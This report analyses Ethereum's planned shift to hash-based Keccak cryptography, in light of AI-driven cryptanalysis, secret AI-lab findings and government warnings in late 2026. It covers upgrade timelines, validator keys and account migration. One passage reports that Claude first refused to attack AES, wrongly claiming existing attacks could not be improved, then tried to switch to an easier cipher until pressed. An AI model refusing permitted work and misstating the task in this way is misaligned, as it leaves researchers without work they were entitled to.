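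Critics dismissed the release as "a complete nothingburger", a phrase The Block used when it covered the papers. Matishak and Martin describe a backlash from security experts, who objected that useful quantum computers were still years away and that RSA was unaffected. The critics were right about present systems, and Anthropic had itself said that the results had no practical consequences today and only lowered its "long-term confidence in structured lattices". That confidence matters for a blockchain whose signatures are meant to last for decades. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, but can't yet tell whether they will make real systems easier to attack. In the meantime, it recommends continuing to adopt the standards at the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

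CIRG also mentions separate research that uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are. The research leads to attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The group doesn't estimate how much computation an attack on any standard would take, so this too is a result about how running time grows, with no known effect on systems in use.

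### Discoveries that the companies kept secret

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a potentially more serious warning. In a statement on the NSA's website, they said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted by Matishak and Martin). The agencies added that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

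The NSA sounded more alarmed in its own notice that day. It called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts. They may not conflict, because the notice was for owners of national security systems, whose secrets must stay safe for decades. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year could still be a significant threat to those owners. Ethereum's signatures don't face that danger, because they aren't used to keep data secret.

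The NSA told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods the government has not approved, including some that cryptocurrencies use. It did not say that anyone had broken them. For systems that cannot yet be upgraded, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the call for a faster transition. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the mathematician Edoardo Persichetti, who was "fairly surprised" to see such a warning and called it quite rare.

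On 3 December Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, added, "This is no longer a drill." Baird describes the remark as an ambiguous warning that RSA and elliptic curves could be in jeopardy. Cloudflare had endorsed the agencies' call the day before, so Prince may have known more than the public did, but his remark contained nothing that outsiders could check. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported the same day that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

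Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The government had been referring to these discoveries. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. They withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery.

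The companies did not name an algorithm either, and The Rupture Brief points out that they did not say whether elliptic curves are affected. They recommend post-quantum standards because these rely on different mathematics, but those standards replace only public-key methods, such as RSA and elliptic curves. Adopting ML-KEM or ML-DSA would do little to fix a weakness in a common cipher or hash function. Judging from this advice, the findings probably concern public-key cryptography, though that still leaves several candidates.

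The secrecy makes it hard to learn more. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST named no algorithms and gave no technical details in its only statement, from 3 December. As he understands it, the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke.

### The BN254 notice

The Ethereum Foundation warned on 6 December, one day after the companies' statement, that BN254 was vulnerable to today's computers. It considered the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets safe.

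A forged SNARK would let a thief withdraw other people's deposits from Tornado Cash. Nobody can edit the contracts that hold the deposits, so the developers could not switch them to a stronger curve. The Foundation therefore asked users to withdraw their funds.

Observatorio Blockchain's *Tras alerta de IA, Ethereum pide sacar fondos de Tornado Cash* (2026) places the notice "after AI alert" in its headline. The chronology is correct, but it doesn't show that AI or the secret discoveries prompted the notice. The outlet's own summary mentions only a risk in the curve, and Abrams and Halvorsen summarise the notice without mentioning AI.

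BN254 also had known problems before AI systems could do this kind of research. In 2016, work by Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu led cryptographers to lower its estimated security from 128 bits to roughly 100. Zcash responded by designing BLS12-381, the curve that Ethereum's validators use now. Still, $2^{100}$ steps are more than today's computers can manage, so the Foundation must have had some reason to believe BN254's security was lower than that. The reason could be one of the undisclosed AI findings or a human discovery. The timing makes a link with AI plausible but does not establish it.

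### What is public about AI and Keccak

Anthropic did not mention Keccak or SHA-3 among its July targets. It did help build CryptanalysisBench, which tests how well language models attack many different ciphers, and planned to use it to track the models' progress. A list of the designs that a model has beaten does not show whether the model tried and failed to beat the others or never tried.

The joint statement of 5 December offers some indirect reassurance about Keccak. Anthropic and OpenAI said that their findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. All three standards finalised in 2024 can use Keccak's core function, so a practical way to find collisions or preimages in Keccak would have affected them. If the statement is accurate, neither company had found one by early December. But it is unclear how hard they had looked, and they could have made progress against versions with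 fewer rounds.

The AES experiment shows why the amount of effort matters. Claude at first refused to look for a better attack on AES, saying that the existing ones could not be improved. When the researcher pressed it, it attacked simpler versions and tried to switch to an easier cipher. The researcher told it to aim for something worth publishing, and it had the main idea three days after the last of three short messages. If Anthropic had stopped after the first attempt, it would have recorded that Claude tried to attack AES and found nothing. A similar failure on Keccak would mean little unless Anthropic also described how long the model had worked and how its researchers had directed it.

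In his May 2026 talk on Poseidon, Khovratovich argued that a cipher or hash deserves trust only after independent researchers have tried in public to break it and failed. By that standard, AI companies' failed attempts would be valuable evidence about Keccak, perhaps as valuable as their successes. CIRG has asked the companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

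### Do the results favour hashes over algebra?

Drake and Julian Ma of Ethlabs both treat AI's progress as a reason to replace Ethereum's cryptography sooner. The preference for hashes requires the narrower claim that AI threatens schemes with algebraic structure more than it threatens hashes. Eli Ben-Sasson had made this argument about lattices in October. The papers of 30 November fit it well, since CIRG attributes the improvement to the algebraic structure in the standards, and the case of Hawk fits too. The announced results against ciphers and hashes have been limited to small gains and versions with fewer rounds.

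LEA, however, mixes data with additions, rotations and XORs, as SHA-256 and BLAKE3 do, and has no algebraic structure comparable to a lattice's. Yet the model turned a computationally infeasible attack on 13 rounds into one that runs on a desktop computer. By that measure, it did at least as well against LEA as against Hawk. Hawk was weakened more because its designers had less room for a security margin. Larger keys would have made it less attractive, so they kept its sizes close to the minimum needed to resist the best known attacks. LEA's designers could add rounds by giving up some speed, and the full cipher has eleven more rounds than the attack covers.

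This suggests that the width of a security margin may matter as much as the kind of mathematics. Keccak has a wide margin. If AI made a comparable advance by turning the theoretical collision attack on six rounds into a practical one, Keccak would still have a margin of 18 of its 24 rounds.

Poseidon is the most algebraic hash on Anthropic's list, but the gain against it was in the same range as the gain against SHA-1. Poseidon may be stronger than its critics feared, or the model may just have spent less time on it. Anthropic described its experiments on these hashes as preliminary, whereas the attacks on Hawk and AES cost about $100,000 each.

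All of this evidence comes from a handful of targets, most of them chosen by one company over less than a year. The companies also decide which results to announce. Their secret findings probably add to the evidence against algebraic schemes, but outsiders can't weigh them without knowing what the models attacked. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not analyse even the most basic ciphers. Abilities are changing so quickly that what AI had broken by December 2026 is a poor guide to what it will be able to break in 2030.

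Theory also gives a reason to expect hashes to outlast other methods. Willison (2026) quotes Green's remark that AI has become good at cryptanalysis at an ideal time, while the world is still choosing its new public-key methods, unless AI undermines all the hard problems or "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt". In Minicrypt, one of five possible worlds that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995, one-way functions exist but public-key encryption is impossible. Signatures would still work there, because they need only one-way functions, and so would most of what Ethereum uses hashes for. Public-key encryption can't exist without one-way functions, because any secure public-key scheme itself gives one.

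That argument does not cover a broad advance in solving problems whose answers are easy to check. Finding a preimage is such a problem, so a proof that P equals NP, meaning that every problem of this kind has a reasonably fast solution, could threaten hashes along with other cryptography. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the effect on cryptography would still depend on how efficient the solution was. Keccak-256 has a fixed output size, so an attacker would need a method that is fast at 256 bits. A method that beats existing attacks only on much larger problems would be as useless in practice as the current quantum attack on ML-KEM.

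## Why Julian Ma and the Foundation say AI makes the change more urgent

Julian Ma, a researcher at Ethlabs, argued that AI was reason enough for Ethereum to hurry. Quantum computers may be years away, but AI "is here today", Ma told the cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph on 25 November 2026. This was the day after the Foundation recommended Keccak-256 and ten days before Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their secret findings. Ma also said that nearly all of Ethereum's core developers wanted to put this work first, and that the network's record of uptime reflected a culture of dealing with threats early.

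Ethlabs is separate from the Foundation, but the two have close ties. Ma and Barnabé Monnot, who has also spoken for Ethlabs, are co-authors of FOCIL, a proposed rule that would make it harder to censor transactions. Monnot used to help lead the Foundation's protocol work. Monnot, Beiko and Stokes (2025) presented the Foundation's plans on its blog in *Announcing Protocol*. They were much more enthusiastic about growth than worried about cryptography. Because of these ties, the agreement between Ethlabs and the Foundation about AI is less independent than it might look.

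Ma claimed more support among the core developers than Monnot, who had said less than two weeks earlier that there was no agreement yet, according to EconoTimes. Opinion may have moved quickly. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), an AI-written summary of the Foundation's first post, reports that researchers and client developers at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference in Mumbai, agreed to speed up the work. The software company Consensys then announced that it was preparing its two clients, Teku and Besu. But EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026) describes developers as still debating the technical path. Most of them probably want the change soon, though nobody has published a count, and it is harder for them to agree on what to postpone.

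### Has Ethereum really never gone down?

*A more secure Ethereum*, on Ethereum's public website, makes the same claim as Ma, that the network has run without downtime since 2015. This is true in the sense that validators, and miners before them, have never stopped producing blocks, but it leaves out the times when the blocks did not become final.

In May 2023, Ethereum stopped finalizing blocks twice in two days, for about 25 minutes on the 11th and a little over an hour on the 12th. A flood of outdated votes had overloaded two clients, Prysm and Teku, and more than a third of the validators' votes went missing. Other clients handled the same votes, so people could still make payments, but anyone who waited for finality before releasing money had to wait longer than the usual 13 minutes or so.

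The network came close to a third failure in December 2025, the day after its Fusaka upgrade. A bug in Prysm cut the share of validators voting to about 75%, and finality requires two thirds. Only about a fifth of validators were running Prysm by then, which kept the damage small. A bug in November 2020 disrupted users more, without any loss of finality. It split computers running older versions of Geth from the rest of the network, and Infura, the service through which many wallets connected, went down for hours.

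The evidence for a proactive culture is mixed too. In January 2019 core developers postponed the Constantinople upgrade at the last moment because the security firm ChainSecurity had found a problem with it. The delay supports Ma's view. But the Ethereum Foundation has also disclosed a severe threat that remained "a clear and present danger" until the Berlin upgrade of April 2021, and another that lasted from September 2022 to March 2024. The developers deserve credit for fixing both before announcing them, but the network was also lucky, since no attacker seems to have exploited either.

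Uptime is a poor measure of cryptographic safety. The network could keep producing and finalizing blocks on schedule while a thief forged account signatures and emptied the accounts.

### Wedderburn, Drake and Buterin on the danger

Kev Wedderburn now considers AI a more urgent risk than quantum computers, which is a recent change of emphasis. In early 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team explained its work mainly by saying that a migration takes years. It did not suggest that a quantum computer was imminent.

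Basis Desk gives two of the developments behind the change. AI models had begun to find vulnerabilities in widely used software, and AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. People trust elliptic curves largely because good mathematicians have tried for decades to find a faster attack and failed. If AI can settle a question on which mathematicians had failed for 167 years, their failure to break the curves is weaker evidence than it used to be. The proof itself doesn't weaken the curves. Cryptographers had long done their calculations as if the hypothesis were true, and knowing that it is true gives nobody a faster way to find a private key.

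EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) reports that Justin Drake expects the danger to appear in 2027 or 2028, from attacks that run on ordinary computers. A day later, on 2 December, EconoTimes reported his warning that AI could expose weaknesses within months. He thinks RSA is the most likely major target, followed by discrete logarithms in finite fields and then on elliptic curves.

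Drake also gave a scale for how bad a weakness would have to be. Cryptographers measure a weakness in bits, and each bit lost halves the attacker's work. The last column below shows how long each number of steps would take at $10^{21}$ steps a second, roughly the rate at which all the world's Bitcoin miners together compute hashes.

| Security of a curve | Drake's judgement | Time at $10^{21}$ steps a second |
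|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | About where current curves stand | 11 billion years |
| 100 bits | Still beyond a nation state | 40 years |
| 80 bits | Possibly within a nation state's reach | 20 minutes |
| 60 bits | Within reach of a large cluster of graphics processors | A thousandth of a second |

A real attack would take much longer, because a step on a curve takes more work than a hash, and mining chips can't compute it. The table still shows how large a discovery Drake has in mind. Going from 128 bits to 80 would require an attack about 280 trillion times faster than the best one known, and nobody has published anything like that for the curve Ethereum's accounts use.

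Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reports that Buterin warned in October that AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital assets. On 6 December he made a much stronger statement, writing that the validators' curve, BLS12-381, was "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". Cryptographers had previously put this curve at around 120 bits of security, so on Drake's scale Buterin was allowing for a loss of perhaps 20 to 40 bits.

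He acknowledged that he had little evidence for this. According to Halvorsen, Buterin cited unverified "whisper networks", meaning private talk among people who may or may not know what the AI companies found. Three days earlier, nine Bitcoin developers had said that they knew of no concrete attack and had no non-public information. Some security specialists share Buterin's suspicion about curves in general. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) agrees with Valsorda that the undisclosed findings probably concern common elliptic curves. It names P-256 and Curve25519, but Ethereum's accounts and validators use neither for their signatures. Latacora, a security firm, was also interpreting the same government advisory as Valsorda, so its agreement adds another expert opinion but no new evidence.

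### The argument step by step

The case for urgency starts with the fact that no one has proved that elliptic-curve cryptography is hard to break. A mathematician, or a company with a strong AI model, could find a faster attack that would run on existing computers, and tell nobody.

Something similar happened to a different kind of curve without AI. In 2012, cryptographers thought that certain pairing-friendly curves over small-characteristic fields (number systems in which adding 1 to itself two or three times gives zero) had 128 bits of security. By 2014, after a series of discoveries, Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel had lowered the estimate for one of them to 59 bits. These discoveries don't apply to Ethereum's curves, which use large primes. The case shows how quickly an estimate of 128 bits can collapse, but such collapses have so far hit special families of curves.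 For well-chosen ordinary curves, the best published attack is essentially the one cryptographers knew when Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985.

Ma and the Foundation also argue that AI makes a discovery of this kind more likely. Anthropic's attack defeated Hawk, a scheme that had passed two years of expert review, which is good evidence that models can now do original cryptanalysis. Whether they will do the same to elliptic curves is a matter of judgement, because Hawk was new and far more people have studied the curves. Drake follows the subject closely, but his window of 2027 to 2028 is a guess, and he has not published a model that produces those dates.

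Drake, Ma and Eli Ben-Sasson also rely on the idea that a curve's regular structure gives an attacker more to exploit than a hash does. Shor's algorithm exploits that structure on a quantum computer, but no one has shown publicly that an ordinary computer can do so on a well-chosen curve. The AI attack on the cipher LEA also shows that a lack of algebraic structure doesn't guarantee safety. Curves seem more exposed than hashes, but nobody knows by how much.

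The claim that replacement takes years has the strongest support. According to Basis Desk, the Foundation considers this change more complex than the Merge, the 2022 upgrade that replaced miners with validators. Ethereum's researchers began working towards the Merge before 2015, and the switch came 21 months after the separate validator chain launched in December 2020. The new cryptography also affects wallets, staking pools and contracts that core developers don't control.

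These points justify starting early even if a break is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a practical attack on Ethereum's account signatures is only 1% a year. Babbush and colleagues found about $200 billion in tokens under contracts whose administrators use those signatures. Each year of delay would then carry an expected loss of up to $2 billion on these tokens alone. A thief could never sell everything they stole, but even a much lower figure would pay for a lot of engineering.

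Drake's dates don't fit this argument well. EconoTimes gives mid-2028 as the target for Ethereum's upgrades, and the Foundation's internal deadline is 2029. If a practical attack appeared in early 2027, the network would need emergency measures before the new signatures were ready. Drake seems to accept this, since he has called on the industry to "calmly begin planning for bunker mode". The case for working faster on Keccak is strongest if the break comes somewhat later than he fears, for example in 2030, when saving a year now could determine whether most accounts have moved in time.

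### Broken mathematics and broken software

"AI risk" in this debate covers two dangers. AI could find a faster way to compute private keys, which would make every program that relies on the curve unsafe at once, even those written correctly. AI could also find a mistake in a particular program, where the mathematics is sound but the code doesn't do what its programmers intended.

For example, a leanXMSS signature, which is hash-based, has 46 chains, and the checker has to complete every one. If a bug made a client skip one, a forger would no longer have to match that chain. The client would then accept signatures it should reject, even if Keccak-256 were perfect. Fixing the bug would take a few lines of code, and a stronger hash would not help.

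EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026) reports that Ethlabs' proposal treats faster cryptanalysis and software weaknesses as separate problems, and that Ethlabs argues defences against quantum computers address only part of the risk. Wedderburn's two examples also divide this way, since the Riemann proof concerns mathematics and the discovery of vulnerabilities concerns software. News reports about "AI-resistant" cryptography tend to conflate the two problems, which makes Keccak-256 sound like protection against both.

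The software danger has more public evidence. Consensys' protocol lead, Kanchan Kaur, wrote that the team behind the Teku client normally receives about 100 vulnerability reports a year, and that the number has risen sharply as AI has improved at finding flaws. Many such reports turn out to be harmless or mistaken, but someone has to read each one. Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026) reports that Ethlabs cited an internal OpenAI model that found and patched about 1,000 vulnerabilities in Linux. The same ability helps both attackers and defenders, and whoever examines a program first has the advantage.

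One of the two defences Ethlabs proposes against bugs is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program follows its specification. Drake says every implementation in the upgrade will get an end-to-end proof of this kind. Such a proof would rule out the skipped chain if the specification requires all 46 chains, but it can't catch a mistake in the specification.

The other defence is client diversity, where validators run programs that different teams wrote independently. If a bug stops a client from working and fewer than a third of validators use it, the others can still finalize blocks. If more than two thirds use one client and it accepts an invalid block, the network could finalize that block. The events of May 2023 and December 2025 show how much these proportions matter. Diversity gives less protection against bugs in cryptography, because client teams often share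 cryptographic libraries. Most consensus clients already use the same library for BLS signatures. If they also shared one program for checking leanVM's proofs, a bug in it could affect nearly all of them.

Moving to Keccak could therefore increase the risk from software flaws for a while. The hash is old and well tested, but leanVM, the aggregators and the record of used leaves are all new. Basis Desk reports that the Foundation has doubled its protocol security team, which is a sensible response to this problem but unrelated to the choice of hash.

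### Objections

**Keccak has structure too.** Each round uses the same simple operations on bits, and researchers have found traces of that regularity in all 24 rounds. Ming Duan and Xuejia Lai published a method that distinguishes the full core function from a random one in about $2^{1575}$ steps. This has no practical effect, because guessing a preimage of the hash takes only $2^{256}$ steps, but a future AI system might find a much better method.

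Nobody can rule that out, but Keccak leaves room for attacks to improve before anything fails. According to Keccak Team's *News archives 2025* (2025), its designers already thought 24 rounds too many during the competition, but wanted the function to withstand any attack they could foresee. They add that researchers have published more papers on attacking Keccak than on any other unbroken hash, including SHA-256. The designers are not neutral, and the number of papers is weak evidence of their quality. Still, the objection applies at least as much to the alternatives, and concern about AI attacks on hashes is a reason to choose the widest security margin available.

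AI has not publicly broken any cryptography that Ethereum's accounts or validators use. Sandle (2026) notes in *Q&A* that even Anthropic's lattice papers do not threaten current encryption systems. A sceptic could reasonably wait for a demonstrated attack on an elliptic curve before accepting years of disruption.

Such a demonstration might come too late. Drake thinks a company could prove that it had found an attack without revealing the method, and that publicly available models trail unreleased ones by about nine months. By that estimate, the world would have roughly nine months to respond before others could rediscover the attack. The Foundation's internal deadline of 2029 is more than two years away, and even Ethlabs' faster proposal, which aims for 2027, could take longer than nine months. The announcement might also shorten that time, because people search harder for something they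 know exists. This argument supports beginning the work before there is proof, but not treating Buterin's rumours as proof.

The worry that haste causes bugs has the most direct support from Ethereum's history. Developers tested Fusaka for months, and a serious client bug still appeared the day after it went live. The new cryptography is a larger change, and its first version will protect everything the validators finalize.

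The earlier example gives a rough way to weigh the two risks. If the chance of a practical attack is 1% a year, finishing a year sooner is worthwhile only if the rush adds less than about one percentage point to the chance of an equally damaging bug. Neither number is known, and a bug in a new proving system could easily be the larger risk. The developers can reduce the risk of a bug by dropping other features from the next upgrades, which leaves more people to review the signature change. They could also require validators to sign with both BLS and leanXMSS for a time, so that a forger would have to break BLS as well as exploit a flaw in the new code. That would use more bandwidth and delay the simplification the Foundation wants, but it would make a fast schedule much less dangerous.

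The speakers are promoting their own plans. Drake proposed a hash-based Ethereum in 2025, when his stated concern was quantum computers. The AI argument came later and favoured the design he already preferred. Ethlabs wrote the proposal that Ma was defending, and the Foundation funds much of the work.

However, Ethlabs withdrew its own proposal, quick slots, from an upcoming upgrade so that developers could work on the new cryptography. It also suggested leaving out FOCIL, which Ma and Monnot had helped to write, if including it would delay that work. People with no stake in Ethereum's roadmap have reached similar conclusions about the danger. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) argued in September that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might break. US agencies and large technology companies have since called for a faster move to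 post-quantum methods.

These outside sources support leaving elliptic curves soon, but they don't specifically support Keccak. Latacora sees no reason to avoid the lattice standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the agencies and companies recommend NIST's standards, two of which are based on lattices. An Ethereum developer could agree with Ma about the urgency and still want accounts to sign with ML-DSA.

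## From recommendation to working upgrade

Developers who agree on Keccak still have to decide when to replace the curves and what to postpone while they do it, and no single body can order the switch.

Developers call a change of rules a hard fork, because computers running the old software reject the new blocks and end up on a separate chain. Each computer runs both an execution client and a consensus client, so every team that writes either kind must implement exactly the same rules by the same date.

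According to the Ethereum Foundation, programmers first try a prototype of a change on a devnet. Core developers next list it as proposed, then considered, then scheduled for inclusion in an upgrade. A poor result on a devnet can send the change back to research. The finished upgrade runs on public test networks before it reaches the main one. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that developers on a 26 November call chose 15 December to activate Glamsterdam, Ethereum's next upgrade, on the Hoodi test network, but did not set a date for the main network.

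### The target dates

Three target years are in circulation, and they cover different amounts of work:

| Who | Target | What should be ready |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's Protocol cluster | December 2029 | Quantum resistance for accounts, validators and blobs |
| Justin Drake | December 2028 | The full post-quantum and post-AI transition |
| Ethlabs, in pqai27 | 2027 | Post-quantum consensus and a post-quantum option for every account |

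The Foundation set a 2029 deadline because it assumed that a code-breaking quantum computer could exist as early as 2030, although it thinks most credible estimates give later dates. Its staff will treat the deadline as fixed until January 2027, when they will reassess it with outside experts.

Drake said at Devcon on 3 November that he hoped for 2028. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s 2029 Quantum Target Is Separate From Drake’s Broader 2028 Hope* (2026) explains that his date also covers the post-AI work, which the Foundation's deadline does not. Some reports have treated 2028 as the Foundation's own target. Basis Desk did so on 12 November in its summary of the Ethlabs proposal, but its summary of the Foundation's post eleven days later gave 2029, with Drake's date as a separate suggestion.

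Even 2029 is ambitious. In September the Foundation expected to ship Glamsterdam in December 2026 and finish the post-quantum work five upgrades later, in 2029, which allows about seven months per upgrade. Ethereum's four upgrades after the Merge, from 2023 to 2025, averaged about ten months apart, and Glamsterdam will arrive more than a year after Fusaka. At a ten-month pace, the fifth upgrade would come in early 2031. Drake's date would require an upgrade about every five months, unless developers put more into each one.

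For this reason, the Foundation has a fallback, which its staff call minimum viable post-quantum. It is a temporary state in which Ethereum could keep operating after quantum computers arrive, but with weaker guarantees. It needs only three upgrades after Glamsterdam, so developers could take a year for each and still finish by the end of 2029. They have managed that pace before, which makes the fallback much more believable than the full plan.

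The September plan gives upgrades without a name a letter and a star:

| Upgrade | Main post-quantum work |
|---|---|
| Hegotá | More flexible accounts (EIP-8141) and the first steps in retiring old BLS withdrawal credentials |
| I* | A registry of validators' new keys |
| J* | The fallback: a basic post-quantum consensus mechanism, data sampling and account transactions |
| K* | None, unless developers move the votes forward from L* |
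| L* | Post-quantum votes, completing the plan |

K* would make SNARKs of block execution mandatory. If developers swapped that change with the votes, they could complete the post-quantum work in four upgrades, at nine months each.

### pqai27 and the Hegotá fork

Ethlabs published pqai27 on 11 November and divided the goal into two stages. Ethereum would be "pqai-ready" once its consensus was post-quantum and every user account had an accessible post-quantum option. It would be "pqai-scaled" once it could also handle its full transaction load with the new cryptography. Ethlabs aims to reach the ready stage in 2027 and treats the scaled stage as a stretch goal.

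A block with the 60-million gas limit of late 2025 can hold about 2,850 plain transfers. The hash-based signature in *SPHINCS minus* that uses the least gas adds about 156,000 gas to each transfer, so the same block would hold only about 340. The network would be safe but crowded and expensive until developers could compress the signatures.

Ethlabs withdrew the quick slots proposal from Hegotá to free up people. The proposal would have shortened the time between blocks. Leaving it out also makes the cryptography easier, because shorter slots leave less time to combine the validators' votes. Ethlabs suggested keeping FOCIL in Hegotá only if the 2027 target remained achievable.

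Under FOCIL, several validators would each list transactions that the next block has to include, which would make it harder for the companies that build blocks to censor anyone. Ethlabs worried that including FOCIL could delay the upgrade. It was also unsure whether FOCIL would work with EIP-8288's combined signature proofs, or with a post-quantum version of Gasper, Ethereum's current consensus protocol. Leaving FOCIL out would allow the execution layer's account changes to ship earlier.

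Core developers have now taken that option. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-written report published on 4 December, says that they agreed to remove FOCIL on their 250th execution-layer call, after its proponents withdrew their support. FOCIL had reached the "scheduled" stage, and in September the Foundation had said that Hegotá's core engineering commitment was to deliver FOCIL and EIP-8141 together safely.

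The decision is the best evidence so far that core developers will give up a major feature for post-quantum work. It also hurts privacy applications, because the Foundation had planned for FOCIL to protect private transactions from censorship. But it does not commit the network to 2027, and the missing specifications and tests still have to be written.

Meeting the 2027 date would also require a different order of work. The Foundation's plan puts post-quantum votes in the fifth upgrade after Glamsterdam, following a redesign of how blocks become final. Ethlabs' interest in a post-quantum Gasper suggests that developers could replace the signatures first and leave the redesign for later. That would save time now, but client teams might have to build and test the vote-combining system twice.

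Developers can count the places where Ethereum still uses elliptic curves, but they cannot use a checklist to show that it is post-AI, because no one can list the mistakes a future model might find in a client. According to Basis Desk, Ethlabs aims only for a network that is "plausibly" post-AI.

### New keys and new votes for validators

Validators need new keys before they can cast new kinds of votes. The registry in I* would record a leanXMSS public key for each validator. At 52 bytes each, the keys of the 898,286 validators active in August would take up about 47 megabytes, which any validator's computer can store.

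The registry's timing matters more than the space it takes up. A validator will presumably authorise its new key by signing it with its BLS key, so anyone who could forge BLS signatures could register their own keys in other validators' names. If Buterin's doubts about BLS12-381 are justified, the registry is one of the most urgent parts of the plan. Yet it comes two upgrades after Glamsterdam, which at the recent pace means the second half of 2028.

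Ethereum has done something similar before. From April 2023, validators whose withdrawal credentials depended on a BLS key could replace them with an ordinary account address, and each block could include up to 16 of these changes. At that rate, all current validators could register new keys in about eight days. Creating the keys may take longer. At three hours per key, an operator with 10,000 validators and 100 machines would need about twelve days.

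The earlier change also shows that some people don't act, since some validators still have the old credentials. The Foundation supports EIP-8365, a proposal to begin retiring those credentials in Hegotá.

About ten client teams are already building post-quantum consensus clients from a shared specification, according to the Ethereum Foundation. The Foundation wants to finish and test the whole consensus design before deploying any of its cryptography, because validators must all use the same scheme and can change it only through another hard fork. Until the new votes arrive in L*, anyone able to forge BLS signatures could still cast false votes, and users could then no longer rely on the rule that anyone who undoes a final block loses a large deposit. Researchers have yet to define what guarantees the fallback would provide instead.

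Some staking companies split a BLS key among several operators so that no single operator can misuse it. They will need another way to share control, because hash-based keys cannot be split this way. According to Basis Desk, staking pools, multisignature wallets, contracts and other tools that depend on BLS also need an overhaul.

### Blobs

Replacing KZG would leave no old data to convert, because Ethereum's clients need to keep blobs for only about 18 days. Rollups would have to update the contracts that check KZG commitments, and a rollup whose contracts nobody can edit could not use the new blobs.

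In its September plan, the Foundation moved hash-based data sampling forward to J*, ahead of the validators' votes. This makes sense for the fallback, since rollups could not operate safely without trustworthy blobs. It also means that one of the less developed parts of the design has to be ready sooner.

### A new signature option for accounts

Hegotá's main remaining feature is EIP-8141, known as Frames. An ordinary Ethereum transaction today must have an ECDSA signature from the account's key. With Frames, a transaction has separate steps for checking permission, approving the fee and carrying out the user's instructions. The account's own code can check permission, so it can use a hash-based or lattice signature instead of ECDSA. An account could also change its key while keeping its identity, according to NewsBTC's *Ethlabs Calls for Ethereum Quantum Protection in 2027 as Upgrade Priorities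 Shift* (2026).

Keeping a permanent address has an advantage over simply replacing ECDSA, because the user only has to change the account's signature scheme. *Migration Strategies for EOAs under the Quantum Threat*, a survey of ways to move ordinary accounts, points out that a new signature scheme sometimes changes how the network derives addresses. The user then has to move every token and permission to a new address.

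Switching an account to Frames does not disable its old ECDSA key, though. Many token contracts let an owner approve a payment by signing a message off the blockchain, and they check the ECDSA signature themselves. A thief who had recovered the old key could still use this method after the switch. The Foundation therefore supports EIP-8298, which would let more accounts become full contract accounts, and EIP-8151, which would make Ethereum's built-in signature check reject the old keys of such accounts. Without something like EIP-8151, many users would believe they had migrated while a thief could still take their tokens.

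Frames is also only a framework, so wallets still have to support a particular signature scheme, exchanges have to recognise the new transactions, and users need a way to recover their accounts. The Foundation's post-quantum team thinks the protocol changes could be finished by 2029 but that moving accounts will take years longer.

Reaching account owners will take much longer than fitting their migrations into blocks. If migrating an account used 200,000 gas, and migrations took up half of every 60-million-gas block, 100 million accounts could move in about three months. The best place to start is with exchanges, bridges and the administrators of large token contracts, because a few thousand of their keys control a large share of the value.

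Rollups need their own migration. A post-quantum Ethereum would not protect a rollup whose administrator still used ECDSA or whose withdrawals depended on a SNARK built on a broken elliptic curve.

### What existing Keccak code saves

Keccak-256 is already used outside execution clients and contracts. Hardware wallets compute it whenever they sign an Ethereum transaction, and consensus clients use it to identify other computers on the network. None of them needs a new hash function, so auditors have one fewer to examine.

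Existing Keccak code only computes hashes. leanVM has to prove that the hashes were computed correctly, which requires a separate description of Keccak-f and a fast prover for it. leanVM's designers had built much of their system around Poseidon, so the November recommendation created new work in what was already the most complicated part of the plan. The existing code is also little help with the rest of the new software, such as the aggregators and the new transactions.

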